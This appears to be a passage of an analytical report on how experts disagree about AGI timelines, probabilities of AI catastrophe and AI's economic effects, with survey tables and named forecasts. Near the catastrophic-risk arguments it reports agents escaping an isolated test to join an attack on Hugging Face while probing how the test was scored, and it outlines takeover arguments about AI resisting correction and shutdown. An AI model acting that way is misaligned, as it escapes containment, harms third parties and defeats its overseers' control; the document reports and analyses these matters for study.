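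In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Such a doubling is consistent with compounding, but it could also come from buying far more computing power and hiring more researchers. The case for compounding would be much stronger if a laboratory doubled its pace in a year when its staff and computing power hardly grew. Outsiders can't check for this yet. The field has no agreed measure of how far AI has automated research, and Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labor.

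### Whether benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work

LEAP's forecasts put AGI about two decades after AI models can reliably complete day-long software tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take eight hours or more. The same panel's median for AGI was 2050. The superforecasters' dates were 2028 and 2047. Both groups evidently think a model could do such tasks reliably and still be far from replacing office workers.

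Some evidence supports their view. Chan and colleagues, who take fast progress very seriously, point out that AI can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive. One study they cite found that many AI-written code changes that pass a standard programming test would not be accepted into the projects they were written for. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A benchmark task has clear instructions and a definite end, while much ordinary work consists of finding out what a client wants or noticing that the instructions were wrong.

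But people who discount benchmarks have to explain why companies rely on AI so heavily in their own work. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A company would hardly let AI write most of its code if the gains existed only in tests. (The share of code doesn't show how much faster the company works, though, since AI may be writing the easiest parts.)

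Forecasters have also underestimated progress on the benchmark itself. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the forecast period left, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is only one forecast, but the same experts may also be underestimating progress over the next twenty years.

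The joint paper's extrapolation to mid-2028 depends on the same measure. Task lengths at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three. In January, Amodei put Claude Opus 4.5 at tasks of about four hours with 50% reliability. Over thirty months, doubling every three months would raise that to about 4,100 hours, or roughly two working years, while doubling every seven months would raise it to only 78 hours, or two working weeks. Chan and colleagues say "several months", which is shorter than the faster trend implies but much longer than the slower one does.

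OpenAI's figure for human intervention would be useful to watch. If it fell from over half to a tenth while agents took on longer tasks, and similar figures came from accountants or civil servants, LEAP's twenty-year gap would look much too long. The gap would look sensible if benchmark scores kept rising but the intervention figure did not change.

### Who has changed their mind, and why

Hinton's change of mind is the best known. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May, when he announced that he had left Google, he gave 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". PauseAI lists a range for him that ends ten years later than the one he gave in May.

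He gave two main reasons. First, he had long assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain, but he now suspected that they already had a better way of learning. A language model held far more general knowledge than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Second, thousands of copies of one model could each learn something different and share it immediately, which people can't do. Digital networks had had this second advantage for decades, so his timeline probably changed because of the first reason and his experience with the newest models. Neither reason implies a particular number of years, which may be why he had so little confidence in the range. Bengio also shortened his timeline in 2023.

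Pachocki describes a similar moment at OpenAI in mid-2023, when he and a colleague saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. They spent the night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. People outside OpenAI could not try such a model until o1-preview was released more than a year later. His present expectation also rests on "internal results", and outsiders cannot check whether these are as impressive as the earlier ones.

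In the surveys, dates have mostly moved closer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the forecast wait for HLMI in ESPAI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, but different researchers answered each time. LEAP has questioned the same people more than once, and their views have changed only a little. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Individual forecasts have also moved in both directions, with Kokotajlo pushing his dates back during 2025 and bringing them forward again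 in 2026.

### The joint paper of September 2026

In their joint paper, Chan and colleagues agree on a lot without agreeing on a date. The 22 authors include senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the economist Anton Korinek, and academics who have never worked for an AI lab. They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also agree that an intelligence explosion driven by software is possible and could bring great benefits and extreme risks. They want governments to prepare now by getting better information from the companies and developing ways to slow or steer automated research.

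They leave open nearly everything a forecaster would need to turn this into a timeline. They give no probability of an explosion and no year for AGI. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, say they lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate, and have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They also allow that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments and supply chains take time.

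A coder could record "on track to automate most" as a probability above 50%, but "within a few years" sets no exact deadline, and saying that full automation "should be taken seriously" is no stronger than saying it "could" happen. This loose wording probably made the joint text possible, but it also means a publisher can't use the paper to fill in dates the signatories haven't given.

The signatures are still informative, because Hinton and Bengio have no product to sell and endorsed the same account of the mechanism as people who do. But the agreement doesn't extend across the whole field, since LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Karpathy did not sign. Forecasters would learn more about timelines from a joint text by Pachocki and LeCun on what language models still can't do, with a test both accept, than from another twenty signatures from people who already expect rapid progress.

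## Where experts differ on catastrophic risk

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence with present methods, says the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) cites AI Impacts' survey as his source. But AI Impacts asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent could have answered 10% while expecting almost everyone to survive.

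### What one figure can refer to

Many people give a "P(doom)", short for probability of doom, without defining doom. They may mean extinction, or a permanent loss of control in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decide what happens to them. Others mean a catastrophe of a set size, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, which could leave the survivors in charge.

Suppose someone gives AI a 35% chance of taking over within ten years, and gives such a takeover a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Her probability of extinction from such a takeover is 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%. A newspaper could print either 35% or 9% as her P(doom). Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ that she can't tell how ESPAI's respondents divide their answers between extinction and other outcomes. She suspects the share for literal extinction is low, partly because some respondents wrote about other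 dangers when they had the chance.

A probability estimate depends as much on its deadline as on the event it describes. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance of extinction per decade would add up to 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4 = 0.54), while a 10% chance by 2100 would mean only 1.4% in the next decade. But the risk may vary, and many worried researchers expect most of the danger in the years when AI first surpasses people.

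Some figures also depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he also thought that governments had a 50% chance of acting in time, and that acting would remove the danger, his overall figure would be 35%. Forecasts without a stated condition include a guess about what governments will do. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania concludes that a low forecast is no argument against regulation, since the forecaster may have been counting on it.

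### Figures from named people

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade", or by about September 2036, was above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes him and adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", although the article itself has it right. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to the next football World Cup and attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower". It seems to have combined Hubinger's number with a date from Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of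 the decade but gave no probability.

Hinton told the BBC the same month that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes another part of his answer: "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A coder should include that remark with the 10% figure.

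| Person | Event | Position | Stated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton (University of Toronto) | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" | September 2026 |
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% | September 2026 |
| Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Extinction, no deadline reported | At least 10% | 2026 |
| Irving (formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | Extinction, no deadline reported | About 50% | 2026 |
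| Williams (OpenAI) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70%, in a news report | September 2026 |
| Christiano (AI safety researcher) | Irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" | "Meaningful risk" | September 2026 |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | September 2025 |
| Yudkowsky (MIRI) | Everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Expects it; gives no percentage | 2025 |
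| Bengio (Université de Montréal) | AI that evades human control | "On the horizon"; no percentage | March 2026 |
| Marcus (cognitive scientist) | Coxon's warning about this decade | Exaggerated as to timing; no percentage | September 2026 |
| LeCun (formerly Meta) | Unstoppable AI takeover | Overblown; no percentage | Quoted in November 2026 |

The figures for Nanda and Irving come from the Palisade interviews, and Smartmania reports that Nanda himself finds 10% absurdly high. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano. Amodei's 25%, which he gave at an Axios conference, is older than the twelve-month limit, and he didn't define "badly". The Irish Times reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI systems could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year, but this warning is about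 what AI could do and doesn't give a probability that it will.

Bengio has called the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity", but a coder should not record this as a one-in-six probability. Yudkowsky's position is easier to misread, because the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. His overall probability of extinction also depends on whether he expects governments to stop the companies.

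Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes Marcus as finding the warning too alarmist about timing but "not implausible". But in the passage it quotes, Marcus called Coxon's account of how the laboratories think plausible, and he was not judging the risk of extinction. In TVW, LeCun says the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will come to filter the information everyone receives.

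Everyone in the table who gives a probability of extinction puts it at 10% or more, and neither LeCun nor Marcus gives one. A median of these estimates would therefore represent only the experts who are worried.

### Results from groups

Surveys include more sceptics, though they ask about different events. The table gives means in brackets where available. The two 2022 groups took part in XPT.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Median (mean) |
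|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (16.2%) |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% (18.3%) |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (34%) |
| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
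| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| XPT's superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |

ESPAI's median doubled in fourteen months, but opinion probably changed much less. The mean rose by only about an eighth. People also tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their answers. Portfolio reports that, across all three wordings of the 2024 question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

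The disagreement among these researchers is much larger than the change. Hanania gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the respondents put the chance of disaster at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

Some critics suspect that people who answer 5% really mean something far smaller, because the format of a question can greatly change people's answers about extinction. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone who believed in one chance in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. She also points out that respondents who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher answers. If 5% were a careless way of writing "almost never", those respondents should give lower answers. Her reply is persuasive for the many answers of 10% and above, but less so for the 1%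 answers, some of which may well stand for much smaller probabilities.

In the XPT, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but some press reports don't distinguish the two groups. The Irish Times attributes 0.38% to superforecasters "and other experts", and the Australian trade publication IDM reports a figure near 3% without saying whose it was. A reader of both could think the tournament had produced contradictory results.

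The safety leaders' 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, partly because the safety leaders' figure includes disempowerment as well as extinction. Part of the difference also comes from who attended the summit, where the 59 answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Two polls from autumn 2026 found similarly wide disagreement. More than four in ten of the researchers in the Cybernews poll put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some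 declined to give an estimate because too little is known. A median would exclude those who declined, although their answer may be the most carefully considered.

### The MIT study and its definition of catastrophe

MIT FutureTech's Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, appears to have the most alarming results. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things carried on as usual. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical countermeasures.

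However, a catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas XPT's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The risks in the study include environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, which could easily cost $100 billion without killing a million people. An expert could therefore be certain that AI will cause a catastrophe of this kind by 2030 and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

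No formula can convert one figure into the other. Readers also cannot add up the 18 risks to get a total, because the risks overlap. For example, one cyberattack on a bank could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

The answer format may also have raised the figures. Experts spread their probability across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread it evenly would have put 20% on catastrophe. This could partly explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with countermeasures. The study is better used for ranking, since the experts judged every risk on the same scale. When they named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5%.

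### What researchers mention without prompting

AI Impacts and XPT asked their respondents to estimate the probability of extinction. The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. ESPAI's respondents also worry more about other risks. Of those who answered in 2024, 83% called the easier spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

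These results are consistent with the 10% median. A researcher who is sure that deepfakes will damage elections, and who sees a 10% chance of disaster at some unknown date, may reasonably name deepfakes first. But someone who had fully considered a 10% chance of everyone dying would probably mention it. The 3% is some evidence that many people who answer "10%" haven't thought through what it implies.

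### Why discussion has not closed the gap

One possible reason experts differ on catastrophic risk is that those who expect AGI sooner consider it more dangerous. This was true of the 59 safety leaders, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Timelines might explain more in a wider group that includes people who expect AGI in 2080.

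Another explanation is that the unconcerned experts don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field found that participants tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

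Field's result may mean that learning the concepts makes people worry, or that people who find the subject implausible never read about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute experiment that offers some evidence on which explanation is right. The experiment brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

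The sceptics had by then heard the main arguments at length from people who believed them, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they stayed near 0.1%. Both sides also expected very capable AI, giving it about a 90% chance by 2100. Much of the disagreement was about speed. When the Institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two sides' medians were 40% and 30%. Twenty-two people are too few to represent either camp, and volunteers for such a project may be unusually attached to their views. But the result is a reason to doubt that another workshop would bring a panel to agreement.

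The participants also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would reduce the disagreement between the two sides. The best one they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to reduce the disagreement by only about 5%.

### The arguments of each side

The argument for a high estimate begins with the premise that AI will surpass people at most kinds of thinking. Developers train models by rewarding good behaviour, which doesn't guarantee that a model has the goals they intended, and they can't yet read its goals from its internal workings. A system with the wrong goals would have reasons to resist correction, and people would fail to stop it because it could out-plan them. Hinton adds, in International Business Times, that such a system could cause chaos just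 by talking to people and could design viruses.

Small differences at each step compound into large differences in the final probability. A forecaster who gives each of the four steps 90%, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). One who gives each step 60% arrives at 13%, and one who gives each 20% arrives at 0.16%. The first and last of these hypothetical forecasters differ by a factor of about 400, although neither gave an extreme probability for any single step.

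The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the first step as usually stated. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes his argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if this continues, AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. That is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be compared, but it is weaker against the point about experiments. Even a system much smarter than any biologist might need years of laboratory work to design a deadly virus, which would give people time to notice.

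Optimists in the Los Angeles Times make a similar argument about the last step. They say AI needs people to build and operate things in the physical world, so the authorities could crack down on the most dangerous attempts. They also point to nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, where people fixed the problem before the predicted disaster. The Y2K example can support either side, since programmers fixed the bug because they took the warnings seriously. A record of past scares also could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down.

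Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the most systematic case for a low estimate in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". The AI Futures Project's "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" rejects several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without having to give it the right goals. The claim about control matters most for catastrophic risk, because if monitoring and restricted access are enough, even a model with bad goals couldn't cause a catastrophe.

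The July attack on Hugging Face counts against relying on today's controls, because around 700 of OpenAI's agents joined it from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. But the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, according to Smartmania, and investigators could read their messages afterwards. Worried researchers see an escape that OpenAI didn't prevent, while sceptics see an ordinary security failure that companies can fix. Sceptics would find it much harder to explain a similar escape under much stricter controls.

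The two camps agree on more than their estimates suggest. The sceptics wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another author of *AI 2027*. Both sides expected AI to remain a fairly normal tool until strong AGI arrives, if it does, and to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. So a few more years of useful but unreliable AI would not show which side is right about the long term.

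### Whether these probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting numbers on the risk at all. In 2026 they republished a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people trust published probabilities because most come from proven methods. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from craters and known orbits. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory for calculating its probability, so forecasters can offer only personal judgment, which looks more solid when expressed as a percentage. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence.

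Their objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts what people may do has to give reasons the public can examine, and "experts said 10%" isn't such a reason. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further, telling The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, often wishful ones, and that their wide spread is a sign that "we are clueless". For example, nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. But a wide spread doesn't prove the risk is small.

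Engineers have tried to build a better basis for estimating risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) looks at methods from the nuclear industry, where a 1975 study of reactor safety divided a meltdown into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the probabilities. This works when engineers can list in advance the ways a reactor can fail. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI that operates in open-ended environments, and the paper finds no agreement on the best available method. The EU's code of practice nevertheless asks AI companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, without defining the term.

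Forecasters can also estimate the chance of smaller, observable disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Researchers can check the forecasts of small losses within a few years, but accuracy on those would be a reason to trust the forecasts of large losses only if both kinds of loss have the same causes. Data on bank fraud by AI, for instance, would help little in predicting whether a superintelligent system would obey its owners.

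The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is Grace's point that every policy already relies on some estimate, including a policy of doing nothing. This is right, but it doesn't justify any particular estimate. An official can check whether a decision would change if the risk were 1% rather than 25%, the lower and upper quartiles in ESPAI. A decision about independent audits of the largest models probably wouldn't change, because audits cost little compared with even a 1% chance of disaster. A decision might change on Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules. If AI would otherwise bring new medicines much sooner, many people could die because of a long ban, so someone who puts the risk at 1% may oppose a ban that someone at 25% would support.

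## Where AI researchers and economists differ on economic effects

Forecasts of growth and employment are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe because statistical agencies publish the figures every year. But forecasting how AI will change growth and employment requires judging both what AI will be able to do, which AI researchers know more about, and what firms and workers will do with it, which economists know more about.

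Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about the two separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 work in the industry and 25 study AI policy. Most of the economists specialise in growth and technology or in AI, and only two come from a list of Nobel winners and other famous names. Of the 4,866 experts the team contacted, 147 (3%) finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The team paid experts by the hour and offered prizes for well-argued answers but, unlike LEAP, did not pay for accuracy.

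### Three scenarios for 2030

Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do so as cheaply and reliably as people can today.

The scenarios closely resemble those in LEAP's first survey. In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews at the level of a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and outperforms all paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate again had to choose "slow".

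| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

These average probabilities barely differ between the groups, but individual estimates vary widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%.

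### What each group expects

The survey asked about four main measures of the American economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything the country produces. Total factor productivity is how much the country produces from a given amount of labor and equipment, so it rises when people find better ways to produce things. Labor-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The survey measured inequality by the share of wealth that the richest 10% of households own.

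Each cell below shows the group's median forecast overall, followed by its median if progress is rapid. The growth figures are yearly averages over the five years before the date.

| Measure (latest value) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 (2.4%) | 2.5 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 5.3 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 2.8 / 4.5 |
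| Productivity growth, 2030 (1.0%) | 1.2 / 2.0 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
| Productivity growth, 2050 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 1.3 / 2.5 |
| Participation, 2030 (62.6%) | 61.0 / 59.1 | 61.1 / 60.0 | 62.0 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 60.6 |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3 / 55.0 | 60.0 / 54.0 | 58.2 / 54.6 | 60.0 / 57.7 |
| Wealth of richest 10%, 2030 (71.2%) | 73.2 / 75.0 | 72.9 / 75.0 | 72.1 / 74.4 | 72.0 / 75.0 |
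| Wealth of richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 80.0 | 74.5 / 75.0 | 75.0 / 80.0 |

The economists give moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance but expect economic growth to stay close to its current rate. The reason they wrote down most often was that new technologies take time to affect the economy. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back. Their overall forecasts still differ from conventional ones. Most official and private forecasters expect growth of about 2% up to 2029, and the Congressional Budget Office projects labour force participation of about 62% in 2050, almost four points above the economists' median.

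A one-point difference in growth also adds up over time. By 2050, the economy is 25% larger in the economists' rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. But every group's median is far below the growth of around 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

Economists and AI experts differ most clearly in the rapid scenario for 2050. The AI experts expect much faster growth than the economists do (5.3% against 3.5%) but a lower median household income ($95,000 against $100,000, after inflation). They also expect workers to receive a smaller share of what the economy produces (40% against 45%).

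The public's overall forecasts are close to the economists', but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. The economists expect labor force participation, recently 62%, to fall by 7 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 2.8 in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which the team rounds down. The calculation uses the slow scenario as a baseline in which AI displaces hardly anyone, but AI in that scenario can still do half of day-long software jobs. The estimate is therefore better read as the difference between the two scenarios than as the total effect of AI.

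### How much of the disagreement is about AI

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, someone who expects 2% growth and someone who expects 20% would largely agree if they had the same AI systems in mind. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of their forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

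Suppose two economists, Ana and Ben, both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. With rapid progress, Ana expects 3% and Ben expects 7%. Each forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point. You can combine their views by drawing many growth figures at random. For each draw, you pick a scenario according to its probability, then Ana or Ben, then a figure from that person's distribution for that scenario.

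1. Their own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario adds 1² = 1 to the variance.
2. In the rapid scenario, their average is 5%, and each of them is 2 points away from it. That gives 2² = 4, but only 20% of draws are rapid, so their disagreement about growth adds 0.8. Without rapid progress they agree, which adds nothing.
3. The two scenarios have different averages, 5% and 2%, around an overall mean of 2.6%. This adds 0.2 × 2.4² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 1.44.
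4. That 1.44 could come from each person's doubt about which scenario will happen or from disagreement about its probability. Ana and Ben both say 20%, so all of it is doubt.

The total is 3.24. The table gives each part as a share of it, next to two of the real economists' results.

| Part of the variance | Ana and Ben | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy, given AI progress | 31% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
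| Disagreement about the economy, given AI progress | 25% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about AI progress | 44% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For 2030, disagreement about how a given advance in AI would affect growth is about fifty times as large as disagreement about how far AI will advance. Both disagreements are small compared with the economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

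Economists could disagree widely about AI progress and the figure could still be 0.3%, because that disagreement counts only to the extent that progress changes growth. Suppose Ana gave rapid progress a 5% chance and Ben gave it 35%, and both expected 5% growth if it happened and 2% otherwise. Their overall forecasts would be 2.15% and 3.05%, and their disagreement about progress would add only 0.2 to the variance. For the real economists, rapid progress raises growth by about one point, so an economist who gives it a 20% chance expects only about 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 7%. The result mainly shows that most of these economists think even rapid progress would change growth modestly.

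The method also counts disagreement about whether the slow or moderate scenario is coming as disagreement about economics, because the team asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario and had to merge the other two. But the median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, and on a rough calculation this problem explains about 2 of the 16 percentage points. Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed better software and worse robots, but Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much.

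Cunningham and Karger et al. can both be right about the forecasts they studied. People who publish forecasts choose which AI to write about, so their numbers differ largely because they make different assumptions about AI. The economists in the survey all had to consider the same scenarios, so they disagreed mainly about economics. Neither result shows why a laboratory head disagrees with a professor, since people who expect the most extreme progress may not have been sampled. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that if computers could do literally everything people do, "things would go bananas". That goes beyond the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all.

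### Forecasts and warnings from named people

Most well-known economic claims about AI either depend on a condition or are warnings without a probability. The first six figures below are as Karger and colleagues report them.

| Who | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years of 2025 | Warning |
| Altman (OpenAI) | "Whole classes of jobs" will disappear while wealth grows enormously | Prediction without a number or date |
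| Acemoglu (MIT) | AI adds about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth | Forecast, given the near-term adoption he thinks realistic |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI adds 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | Forecast, depending on adoption and on how many tasks are worth automating |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to output per worker in the most exposed countries | Ten-year forecast |
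| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Forecast, if AI can broadly replace human labor |
| Korinek (University of Virginia) | Growth of up to 18% a year | Scenario, if AGI arrives |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (Princeton) | Advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy | Argument without a number |

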